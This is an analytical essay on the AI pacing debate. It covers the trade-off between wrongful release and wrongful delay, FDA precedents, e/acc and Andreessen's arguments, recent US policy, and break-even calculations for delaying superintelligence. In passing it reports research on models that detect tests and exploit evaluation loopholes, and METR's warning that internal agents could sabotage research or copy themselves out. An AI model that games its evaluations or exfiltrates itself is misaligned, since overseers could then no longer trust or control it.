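# Analysis paralysis and blind building: the accelerationist critique of safety caution and the search for a middle ground

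## Two mistakes in timing a new technology

Analysis paralysis and blind building are opposite mistakes in deciding when a new technology is ready. Analysis paralysis means continuing to deliberate or test when doing so is no longer worth delaying the benefits, most clearly when the technology is safe. Blind building means building or releasing a technology without the checks that would reveal serious harm in time to prevent it. The clearest case is the release of a harmful technology.

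Both accusations are now common in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI). Accelerationists hold that technology, especially AI, should advance faster and with fewer restraints. One group of them, the online movement "effective accelerationism", wants the fastest progress possible. Safety advocates want stronger checks on AI development, a slower pace, or both. Some people share both worries. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless. He favored slowing down. Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that the four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on September 12, 2026.

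The vocabulary for these two mistakes is older than the AI dispute. *Between “Paralysis by Analysis” and “Extinction by Instinct”*, an article for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes both in phrases borrowed from a 1970 textbook. It opens with the businessman Ross Perot complaining about General Motors. Where he came from, he said, people who saw a snake killed it. At GM, they hired a consultant on snakes and then formed a committee, while the snake went on crawling around the factory floor. The story assumes that everyone can recognize a dangerous snake, but people often can't yet tell whether a new drug or AI system is dangerous.

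### Why reducing one error usually increases the other

Scholars have studied the two errors most closely in drug regulation. Carpenter and Ting, in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, describe safety regulators who may approve bad products, or may reject or delay good ones. Statisticians call such errors "Type I" and "Type II", but writers on regulation don't apply the labels consistently. Carpenter and Ting use Type I for approving a bad product, while Williams (2018), in *The Food and Drug Administration's Invisible Victims*, uses it for rejecting or delaying a good one. The names "wrongful release" and "wrongful delay" avoid this confusion.

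The two errors trade off against each other. Suppose reviewers give every product a safety score. Good products tend to score higher than harmful ones, but the tests are noisy, so some good products score badly and some harmful ones score well. Raising the pass mark blocks more harmful products but also more good ones, while lowering it lets more of both through. As long as the scores overlap, no pass mark eliminates both errors. A better test, one that separates the two groups' scores more clearly, helps reduce both.

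Adding reviewers of the same quality is not a better test in this sense. Suppose each reviewer misses one harmful product in five and wrongly blocks one good product in ten, and two reviewers make their mistakes independently. If both must approve, 4% of harmful products get through, but 19% of good ones are blocked. If one approval is enough, 1% of good products are blocked, but 36% of harmful ones get through. Carpenter and Ting report the same pattern from earlier research on how agencies organize themselves, in which sequential reviews reduce wrongful approvals but increase wrongful rejections, and parallel reviews do the opposite.

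Pressure for speed can also cause errors. In Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), Carpenter discusses the deadlines that Congress set for drug reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a medicine before anyone can sell it in the United States. By his account, doubling the penalty for missing a deadline could increase the resulting error fourfold or more.

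People ask for more time because it usually brings more data and a better test, but the delay also holds up every good product in the queue.

Suppose that 100 products are awaiting approval. Of these, 95 are good and 5 are harmful, and nobody knows which are which. An extra year of review for all of them would catch one more harmful product. Each good product, once in use, saves 100 lives a year. The extra year therefore costs 95 × 100 = 9,500 lives, and it pays only if the one product caught would have killed more than 9,500 people. (Harmful products that the extra year misses don't change the sum, on the assumption that they do the same damage a year later.)

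In general, let G be the number of good products, b the lives each saves per year, d the delay in years, c the number of extra harmful products caught, and H the deaths each of those would have caused. The delay is worth it when

c × H > G × b × d.

Better testing makes the inequality easier to satisfy. If reviewers could learn the same thing in a month, the delay would need to prevent only about 790 deaths to be justified, rather than 9,500. If the extra year caught all five harmful products instead of one, each would need to have killed only 1,900 people on average. And if an early screen could narrow suspicion to ten products, nine of them good, reviewers could hold those ten and release the other 90, which would reduce the lives lost to delay to 900.

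Most harmful products would not cause 9,500 deaths, but Carpenter and Ting recount one that may have caused far more. Vioxx was an arthritis drug that Merck withdrew in 2004. An FDA epidemiologist suggested in a controversial memo that it was responsible for 27,000 to 55,000 deaths between 1999 and 2003, compared with other drugs of its class. Catching one such product would outweigh the harm of the extra year about three to six times over. As an example of harm from delay, Carpenter and Ting cite the late arrival in America of beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs, which one critic of the FDA blamed for more than 10,000 deaths a year. They warn that this estimate had no rigorous statistical method behind it and that they know of no replication. Both figures are weak evidence. Still, the Vioxx numbers suggest that the case for long review depends heavily on rare, very harmful products, and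 much less on the more common, mildly harmful ones.

Regulators rarely do this calculation openly. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) describe the trade-off as implicit in drug approval and propose designing clinical trials to minimize the total expected harm from both errors.

### Visible and invisible victims

Even someone who had done the calculation might not act on it, because one kind of victim is easier to see than the other. When a drug kills patients, they can be identified, and their families can talk to reporters. But if a good drug spends an extra year in review, the people it would have saved die of the illness they already had, and nobody can say who they were.

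Critics of the FDA use this to explain its behavior. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) describes people who die waiting for a drug as filling an "invisible graveyard". An article from the Cato Institute (2016) adds that wrongful delay is the safer mistake for an official's career, because the media usually ignore it. Manufacturers seldom complain either, since they don't want to antagonize the agency or alarm their investors. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, also by critics, argues that wrongful release tends to correct itself, whereas wrongful delay doesn't, presumably because a harmful drug on the market produces evidence of its harm, while a drug that nobody can buy produces no evidence of the good it would have done.

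This is a plausible account of incentives, though it doesn't measure how many people lie in the graveyard, and it overstates the contrast. Vioxx patients suffered heart attacks and strokes, which are common anyway, so nobody could have identified most of the individual victims. The withdrawal came only after a controlled trial showed a doubled rate, and the "self-correcting" process took about five years. The people waiting for a drug are not always quiet, either. Carpenter and Ting note that groups representing patients with a disease may push for quicker approval, and according to Harvard Magazine, investors and financial analysts join them as a deadline approaches.

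Outside drug approval the imbalance often runs the other way. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, observes that the benefits of innovation tend to be anticipated, concrete and immediate, and to go to particular people, while the harms tend to be unanticipated, diffuse, delayed and shared. A company with a finished product can count its likely customers but not the people whom the product will hurt in five years. The FDA is unusual because an official has to approve a drug before it can be sold, and the public blames that official if the approval was a mistake. Where a technology has no such gatekeeper, it is released by default, and the invisible victims may well be the people harmed by blind building. So the argument about the FDA doesn't automatically transfer to AI. Whether it applies in a given case depends on who is deciding and what they get blamed for.

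### The Collingridge dilemma

Early in the life of a technology, another year of review may not teach the reviewers anything, though the example of the 100 products assumed it would. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, made this problem the center of his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He argued that people can still control a technology while it is young, but they don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", as he wrote in a passage that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

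Many effects of a new technology are hard to predict because they depend on how large numbers of people use it, which no laboratory can test. Meanwhile, the technology becomes harder to change as businesses and habits grow up around it and those who depend on it resist change. Cars are a standard example. Scientists worked out only in the 1950s that car exhaust was producing the smog over Los Angeles, by which time there were millions of cars. The cleanup eventually came. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts this kind of delayed correction as a success, provided that nature does not collapse suddenly in the meantime.

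Waiting therefore improves the test but reduces the power to use its results. That can be a reason to act early. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) points out that when harms cascade, early action on thin information may prevent damage that better-informed action can no longer prevent later. But *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting too early can lock in measures that don't work and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

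Both mistakes seem hard to avoid with AI. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) reviews research finding that the spread of systems that generate text and images outpaced policy, and that many risks became apparent only after wide deployment. There is also little time to react. Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could hardly produce one sensible line of code four years ago and now write most of the code at the leading AI developers. Testing is the one thing that could reduce both mistakes at once, but it has become harder in one important respect. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release.

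*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless. He advised favoring technologies whose mistakes can be found quickly and fixed easily, and keeping alternatives available. Genus and Stirling think his account says too little about politics, because he did not explain who counts as affected by a technology or how those people would get any influence over it. Defenders of the precautionary principle, a family of rules saying that lack of proof of harm is no reason to leave a serious threat unchecked, also do not think the dilemma is hopeless.

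Regulators have also done better than the starkest form of the dilemma would predict. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that they have done well where the technology was new but the way it caused harm was familiar, as with a new factory that emits a known pollutant. They have struggled where the mechanism of harm was new, or where the danger depended on how people chose to use a very general capability. The article counts AI among the technologies defined so loosely that one name covers many different activities and risks, which makes it easy to regulate the wrong thing.

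### Three things that can be slowed

An AI model is a computer program that, in most cases today, has learned from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it based on examples. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. A misaligned model may be able to do what they want but use that ability for something else. Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does more of that research. Amodei says this has begun across the industry and is the main reason AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026.

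When someone proposes to "slow AI down", they could mean slowing research and training, so that new models gain capabilities more slowly. They could mean slowing release, so that a finished model reaches the public later. Or they could mean slowing use, so that hospitals, schools and businesses adopt existing models more gradually. These proposals have different drawbacks and prevent different harms.

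Slower use hurts some people now, such as a patient whose hospital puts off a diagnostic tool that works. Neither slower use nor a check just before release does much about a dangerous model still inside the company that made it. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from METR, an organization that evaluates frontier models, makes this argument about AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). Agents working inside a company could sabotage research or copy themselves to outside computers, possibly even during training, so a test just before release would come too late. Companies that delay releases but train at full speed also end up with models much stronger than anything the public has seen.

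Those now asking for a slower frontier mostly want slower training. Amodei defines pacing as giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators to confirm it, and says this does not mean halting training. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. The signatories want the option of slowing that work, but do not ask anyone to use existing models less.

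Accelerationists and safety advocates tend to argue about different things here. An accelerationist who complains that rules keep good tools from doctors is talking about the use of AI, while a safety advocate who answers that capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to check them is talking about training. Both could be right, and a person could consistently want existing AI to spread faster and the next generation to arrive more slowly.

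Even so, the conflict remains. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and if the cures depend on models nobody has trained yet, slower training delays them. The people this delay would harm are even harder to see than those waiting on the FDA, because the drug that might have saved them doesn't exist.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that society has had the most control over dangerous technology at the research stage. It gives the example of early experiments in combining DNA from different organisms, which scientists suspended in the 1970s while they assessed the risks. But that control came largely from public funding and from small, close-knit communities of researchers. Frontier AI companies are commercial rivals, and the employees' statement describes each company and country as under intense competitive pressure not to slow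 down alone.

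## Who argues that caution has gone too far, and what they claim

Much of the complaint that fear is holding AI back can be traced to a handful of pseudonymous Twitter users in 2022 and one venture capitalist in 2023. Many people who would never call themselves accelerationists now repeat parts of it.

The first of these critics were Twitter users. In May 2022, an account called Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* describes the announcement as partly a joke and the name as a jab at effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and worries a great deal about AI. Forbes later identified the man behind the account as Guillaume Verdon, who had worked in physics. In a March 2023 conversation, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *Twitter Spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), he said the founders used to meet online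 to talk about the meaning of life and bonded over "ripping on EAs and AI safety". They developed their theory a little later.

### An argument from physics

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, e/acc founders Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) start from the work of Jeremy England, a physicist who studies how life began. On their reading, matter tends to rearrange itself to capture and use up more energy. Living things do this, and intelligent ones do it better because they can spot patterns that lead to new resources. They see companies and states as larger organisms that compete for resources in the same way. Because capitalism moves resources toward whichever of these is most useful, they count it as a form of intelligence too. They conclude that people should help speed up the whole process and follow the "will of the universe". They have no special loyalty to biological life, and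 Beff expects that intelligence will have to move into non-biological material to reach the stars.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because even if the universe does favor whatever consumes the most energy, predicting an outcome gives nobody a reason to help bring it about. A commenter on the post made this point by imagining a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because the will of the universe is for her nutrients to return to the ecosystem.

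The founders also make a better argument, about control, partly because it doesn't depend on the physics. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* argues that regulators see only a fraction of what goes on in an economy, reason about it with crude models, and receive information that has degraded on its way up to them. The post concludes that it is wiser to let many people try many things and let competition sort out the results. It cites the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that the more the members of a population differ in fitness, the faster its average fitness rises.

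But average fitness rises in Fisher's theorem because the less fit leave fewer descendants. Selection requires failures that the population survives. People can learn a lot from a hundred bankrupt startups, but they would learn much less from an accident that hurt everyone at once, which the theorem doesn't cover.

### Andreessen's two essays

Marc Andreessen brought the critique to a much larger audience with *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay published in June 2023 by a16z, the venture capital firm he co-founded. *Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* (Shin, 2023) quotes his explanation that a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. He had some grounds for thinking the mood had changed. That March, more than a thousand people, many of them AI researchers, had signed an open letter asking labs to pause training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least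 six months. In May, leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI.

Andreessen discusses five fears: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take people's jobs, worsen inequality, or help bad people do bad things. He rejects all but the last. To address that one, he proposes enforcing existing laws, since nearly every harmful use he has heard of is already a crime, and using AI for defense. He considers the greatest danger to be that China will reach AI dominance before the West does.

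He dismisses the fear that AI will kill everyone, arguing that AI is only math and code, has no goals, and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He also complains that people who hold this fear can't state a testable hypothesis. The toaster argument has become less convincing. A system doesn't have to be alive to pursue an objective in ways its makers never intended, and Bengio and colleagues now report models that exploit loopholes in their own evaluations. The demand for a testable hypothesis was fair in 2023, and findings like that one partly meet it.

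Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) is broader and angrier. He describes a six-decade "demoralization campaign" against technology, under names such as "existential risk", "tech ethics", "risk management" and the precautionary principle. He writes that slowing AI will lead to deaths that AI would have prevented, and he calls these deaths "a form of murder". He puts Beff Jezos and bayeslord at the top of his list of "patron saints". He also had "e/acc" in his Twitter handle, according to 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder*.

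The line about murder assumes that the delayed system would have saved more people than it killed. If it would have killed more, then by the same reasoning the delay saved lives. To judge whether a particular delay is a mistake, someone still has to estimate both numbers.

### Five premises, and who needs them

Without the rhetoric, the critique comes down to five claims:

1. Technology is the main source of human welfare. Andreessen argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology, and that the first two are running into limits.
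2. Delay costs lives, because people die of things that the delayed technology would have prevented.
3. Regulators and safety staff get the blame for accidents, but nobody blames them for delay, so they wait too long.
4. People find and fix a technology's faults best by using it.
5. Rivals will not wait, so whoever pauses hands the technology to someone else, possibly someone worse.

Hardly any of these critics need all five claims. The founders of e/acc rely mostly on the claim about learning through use and an unusual version of the claim about welfare, in which the goal is the growth of civilization and intelligence, human or otherwise. They don't need the claim about blame, because they think no regulator could know enough to do the job, even with perfect incentives.

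Free-market opponents of prior approval, such as the FDA's critics at the Cato Institute and FEE, need far fewer philosophical assumptions. They have to believe that most products awaiting approval are good and that delay is harmful, but not that technology is the main source of welfare. The claim about blame is very important to their argument because it explains why competent regulators would keep making the same mistake. Their argument also depends on learning through use, or at least on some way to catch bad products after release.

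People who argue from national competition need little more than the claim about rivals, as long as coming second would be dangerous. This makes them awkward allies for the other two groups. The American atomic bomb project was also a race, and the government ran it in secret and under tight control. Someone who wants to beat China may be happy for officials to inspect every frontier model and hold one back if it could help an enemy. If China agreed to slow down and others could verify it, this argument for speed would fail, but the e/acc and free-market arguments would be unaffected.

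### Who gets blamed for what

If experts suffer for accidents but get away with delay, that would explain why they are systematically too cautious and not just now and then. Andreessen makes a muddled version of this claim in his manifesto when he accuses experts of "playing God with everyone else's lives, with total insulation from the consequences". Experts with total insulation would have no reason to lean towards either caution or risk.

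There is fairly good testimony that drug regulators were once criticized much more for approving drugs than for failing to approve them. Alexander Schmidt, then head of the FDA, said in 1974 that he couldn't find a single case of a congressional committee investigating the agency's failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticizing its approvals were too frequent to count. The imbalance is probably smaller now, after AIDS patients protested outside the agency's headquarters in 1988 and Congress set review deadlines in 1992.

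No official could veto the release of a frontier AI model when Andreessen was writing. In the United States, company executives facing close competition made that decision, and safety staff could warn them but usually couldn't block a release. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems smarter than people, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His is only one account, and he had a grievance, but it describes too little caution, the reverse of the FDA's problem.

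Andreessen could base a reply on an estimate he cites for another purpose. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of the value it produces. If so, companies may have too little reason to hurry, because nearly all the benefit of hurrying goes to other people.

Whether they do depends on how much of the harm they would have to pay for. Suppose that releasing a product would bring society benefits B and expected harm H, and that the company would capture a share s of the benefits and bear a share k of the harm. Society gains from the release if B > H. The company gains if

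s × B > k × H.

The two conditions agree only when s and k are equal. When s is Nordhaus's 2% and lawsuits and lost customers would make the company bear 10% of the harm, it will release the product only if the benefits are more than five times the harm. Andreessen's side is right to complain in that case. If the company would bear only 1% of the harm, it will release a product that does almost twice as much harm as good.

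Two features of frontier AI make companies more likely to move too fast. First, a company can't pay out more than it owns, so the larger the disaster, the smaller the share of the damage it bears. Second, the 2% figure understates what a company gains from releasing early. A lab that releases a month before its rival wins customers the rival would have had, which is a large gain for the lab but, for society, mostly a transfer between companies.

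Away from frontier development, incentives can favor caution instead. A hospital can expect a lawsuit if it adopts a faulty diagnostic tool, but probably not if it never adopts a good one. So the claim about blame is most believable when applied to cautious institutions' use of existing AI, and least believable when applied to the training of new models.

Andreessen's second argument is about incentives and comes from the economics of Prohibition. Baptists supported the ban on alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported it because it made them rich. He thinks AI regulation is likewise supported both by people who sincerely fear the technology and by companies that want rules to shut out competitors. He adds that some safety researchers are "paid to be doomers" and that people should therefore discount what they say.

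By that standard people should discount Andreessen too, since he closes the essay by saying how thrilled his firm is to back AI engineers. The argument about companies is more serious. A suspicious reader could take the four biggest labs' endorsement of a slower pace for a cartel in the making. It doesn't fit the bootlegger pattern very well, though. A bootlegger wants rules that burden small rivals more than himself, such as expensive licensing. A limit on frontier training binds the leaders first, and gives everyone behind them time to catch up. (If the limit applied to the followers as well, it would freeze the leaders in place, and the suspicion would be more reasonable.)

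### Doomers, decels and the people who reject both

Both sides label their opponents with terms those opponents didn't choose. Studio Dirt lists several terms for safety advocates that were used on Twitter in 2023. A "doomer" thinks AI will bring humanity to a tragic end, a "decel" (short for decelerationist) wants to slow technology or growth, and a "safetycel" wants safety to come first. Safety advocates mostly don't use these terms for themselves. Accelerationists apply "decel" to people with little in common, from opponents of economic growth to AI researchers who want another six months of testing.

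The labels also make the two sides look further apart than they are. The New Atlantis reports that both Verdon and bayeslord have repeatedly said they support work on aligning AI with human welfare, which bayeslord called "reliability engineering". They object to using fear as the main guide to the pace of technology. The dispute is also not between left and right. Effective accelerationists split about evenly in a Twitter poll about their politics, though a Twitter poll is weak evidence.

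Much of the disagreement is about how likely highly capable AI is to cause an existential catastrophe. In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Émile Torres quotes Verdon as putting the chance at "zero or near zero". Someone who accepts that estimate and cares about the benefits will find most of safety advocates' proposals wasteful, while someone who puts the chance at one in twenty will find Verdon's program reckless, even if they agree about markets, medicine and the FDA. The physics in the founding post provides very little support for Verdon's estimate. The post does argue that evolution will favor higher forms of intelligence, but that doesn't imply that humans would survive the change.

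Another group thinks both sides are talking about the wrong thing. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) observed that optimists and pessimists both believed AI would determine the fate of civilization, while other critics, many of them academics, dismissed both views as "AI hype". Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher who studies the social harms of AI, is among the best known of these critics. She called the e/acc crowd "absolutely bonkers" when the movement launched, but she and three co-authors also criticized the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause. They warned against being distracted by an imagined utopia or apocalypse when companies were already doing harm with existing systems.

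The writer Molly White made a similar case in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*. She describes effective altruism and effective accelerationism as a thin layer of philosophy over Silicon Valley's usual impulses. She writes that both movements assume super-powerful AI is coming soon, which leaves little room to discuss badly paid hidden labor, biased algorithms or the rights of artists, and she thinks this distraction is intentional.

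Very capable AI was easier to dismiss as a fantasy in 2023 than it is now, but the complaint about attention is still a good one. A biased hiring system harms people whether or not a more powerful model arrives next year, and a six-month pause in training would not help them. White's suspicion about motives is harder to assess, because many people in both movements held their views before there was any money in them.

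By September 2026, three groups were too few to cover the debate. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for the broadcaster NPR, describes a range of competing voices and ideologies. Its opening picture shows Gebru alongside Anthropic's Dario Amodei, the White House adviser David Sacks and the right-wing populist Steve Bannon.

### From manifestos to government

In February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". He also made a version of the bootlegger argument, saying that when a massive incumbent asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether it would benefit the people or the incumbent.

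The White House followed in July with *Winning the Race* (2025), usually called the AI Action Plan. It directs federal agencies to look for rules that hold AI back, and to consider a state's AI regulations when they award AI-related funding. Accelerationists could welcome both directives. But the plan's title and its provisions for evaluating frontier models for threats to national security owe more to the argument from rivals than to any belief in free experiment.

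The difference became important in June 2026. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that an executive order that month called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on July 1. OpenAI at first limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

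So an administration that had mocked hand-wringing ended up with something close to the power that free-market accelerationists most dislike. Congress can now summon a US official who had the power to hold back a model and blame them for an accident, as it did with Schmidt at the FDA. If accelerationists are right about incentives, American officials should become more cautious. But nineteen days is a short delay by the standards of drug review, and one episode isn't enough to tell whether they will.

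By then the argument also involved money, mostly spent through super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes the super PACs with ties to OpenAI and a16z as trying to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. The largest network is Leading the Future. Its main opponent is Public First, which favors regulation, and Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to that side in February 2026.

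Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), published by the news site The Intercept, tracked the spending. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) repeats its main figures. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI regulation bill and was running for Congress. He lost, and said afterward that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

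Leading the Future held back in the general election. It had spent $7.4 million by October 26, with $34 million left, and only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races. Sledge attributes the change of tactics to a backlash from both parties. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs still lost. Public First called the result "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation.

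That reading is too simple, because Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins and many Republicans lost with or without help from AI companies. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI didn't seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But it concluded that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although a bill would still need President Trump's signature.

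Opinion polls measure views on the pace of AI development more directly, and in them accelerationists are in the minority. An AP-NORC survey shortly before the election was headlined *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). People who gave that answer may have been thinking of chatbots in classrooms, data centers near their towns, or models that no one outside the company has seen. Slower training would help with only some of these.

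## What delay costs, and how much safety it must buy

Andreessen's charge that slowing AI amounts to murder rests on an argument with four premises:

1. AI will bring very large benefits, above all by preventing deaths.
2. Those benefits will come sooner if AI develops faster.
3. The people who die in the meantime count.
4. The delay doesn't reduce the risk of catastrophe enough to make up for their deaths.

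Hardly anyone disputes the third premise, which covers an enormous number of people. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) puts deaths from disease, aging and other causes at 170,000 a day. The fourth premise is about amounts, so we first need to know how much risk a delay would have to remove.

### The break-even sum

About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths as soon as it arrived, and that an AI catastrophe would kill everyone. A year's delay would then lose 60 million lives. Each percentage point by which the delay reduced the risk of catastrophe would save 82 million lives on average, or 1% of everybody. Counting only people now alive, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it cut the risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points (60 ÷ 82).

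In general, let m be the share of people who die each year (0.73%), f the share of those deaths that AI would prevent, x the share of humanity that a catastrophe would kill, and d the delay in years. The risk has to fall by more than

f × m × d ÷ x.

If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, a year's delay needs to remove only 0.07 percentage points of risk. If a catastrophe would kill half of humanity rather than all of it, the original figure doubles to about 1.5 points. The length of the delay matters just as much. A one-year delay that removed ten points of risk would save far more lives than it lost, while a ten-year delay that removed one point would lose about seven times as many lives as it saved.

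The formula slightly overstates the loss from waiting, because curing a person's cancer does them little good if the same AI then kills everyone. We should therefore multiply the deaths from delay by the chance that the launch goes well, which means that people lose less by waiting when the AI is more dangerous. If that chance is 50%, the reduction in risk needed to justify a year's delay is less than 0.4 percentage points.

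Counting years of life instead of lives also changes the result, since most people who die in a given year are old. Suppose AI cured whatever was about to kill them but did nothing about aging, and they lived 15 more years on average. People in general have about 40 years left. A year's delay would then cause the loss of 60 million × 15 = 900 million years of life, and a catastrophe would cause the loss of 8.2 billion × 40 = 328 billion. The break-even falls to about 0.3 points, or 0.03 if AI prevents a tenth of deaths. If AI also stopped aging, the break-even would return to 0.7 points, because a cancer patient who died during the delay would lose the same number of centuries of life as a victim of the catastrophe.

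### Counting people who don't exist yet

All of this leaves out future generations. Bostrom (2003) counts them in full in *Astronomical Waste*. The cluster of galaxies that contains the Milky Way has about ten trillion stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them loses more than ten trillion possible lives.

Bostrom concluded that safety should take priority over speed, even though this looks like an extreme accelerationist argument. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people can influence lasts for years or decades. A year's delay therefore loses perhaps a billionth of the future, whereas extinction loses all of it. He calculated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. By that calculation, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by just a ten-millionth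 of a percentage point.

The conclusion depends on treating the creation of a happy life as a benefit much like saving one, and on discounting lives in the distant future little or not at all. It doesn't depend on settling other galaxies. If 130 million babies are born each year for the next thousand years, and each counts as much as a person alive today, the break-even falls from 0.7 points to about 0.04.

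This result depends heavily on the assumption that the world is safe while it waits. Binder (2021) drops that assumption in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) If pandemics, nuclear war and similar dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and advanced AI would end those dangers, then a year's delay has to cut the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile. This holds however many future people there are, because extinction from either source would destroy the same future. The required reduction is a million times the one in *Astronomical Waste*. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could turn out to be a rational gamble for humanity.

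Accelerationists have two further replies to the longtermist case, which gives great weight to the far future. The first is that an AI that destroyed humanity would still exist and could settle the galaxies itself, whereas an asteroid would leave the Earth without any intelligent life. On this view, the loss would be eight billion lives, which is terrible but no longer astronomical, and has to be weighed against the billions of lives AI might save.

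This works only if the AI's civilization would be worth about as much as the one it replaced. Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. A galaxy full of machines that feel nothing, or that pursue something worthless, would meet the second condition. Nobody knows whether machines in an AI civilization would have experiences, but someone who thinks the chances are even still has half of an astronomical number at stake.

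The second reply is that we can't predict the far future well enough to base AI policy on it. Experts can't agree on what a housing policy will do in thirty years, and nobody would accept a war today on the promise of benefits in a billion years. This is right for most effects of AI, and it's a good reason to distrust claims that a small delay will put civilization on a better path forever. Extinction is an exception, because its long-run effect on humanity is easy to predict. But the longtermist argument requires that a delay prevent extinction rather than only postpone it, and that is harder to predict.

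### A patient who can postpone the operation

*Astronomical Waste* already noted that the answer changes on a "person-affecting" view, that is, for someone who cares only about people who exist now. That person has to balance the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that people will die of old age before the benefits arrive. The 2026 paper works out this view in detail.

Bostrom compares humanity developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The operation might kill the patient, but without it the disease will. He objects to the alternative comparison with Russian roulette.

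He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If the launch has a chance p of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

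which is true for any risk below 97%. If the AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure is easy to misuse because it leaves out the option of waiting. Most people who want slower AI would be happy to have the cures later. People still alive after a five-year delay would also get the 1,400 years, so those years appear on both sides of the comparison. That leaves roughly the break-even calculation, which Bostrom turns to next. He assumes that safety work removes a fixed proportion of the remaining risk each year. The best time to launch is when another year of work would save no more lives than would be lost to ordinary causes during that year.

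Most of the waits he recommends are short. If the initial risk is 20% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait is eight months. If the initial risk is 1%, he would launch immediately unless safety work were extraordinarily fast. Very slow safety progress also favors an early launch in most cases, because waiting then reduces the risk very little.

These figures depend on an assumption in an appendix. To get an average of 40 years of remaining life, Bostrom has one person in 40 die every year, which is 2.5%. The real rate is 0.73%. His average is about right, but most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. Over the next few years, which is the period in dispute, people in his model die more than three times too fast. Putting the real rate into his formula gives noticeably longer waits:

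| Initial risk | Remaining risk removed each year | Best wait at Bostrom's death rate | Best wait at the real death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | none | none |
| 5% | 50% | 7 months | 2.4 years |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 12 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9 years | 20 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 5.7 years |

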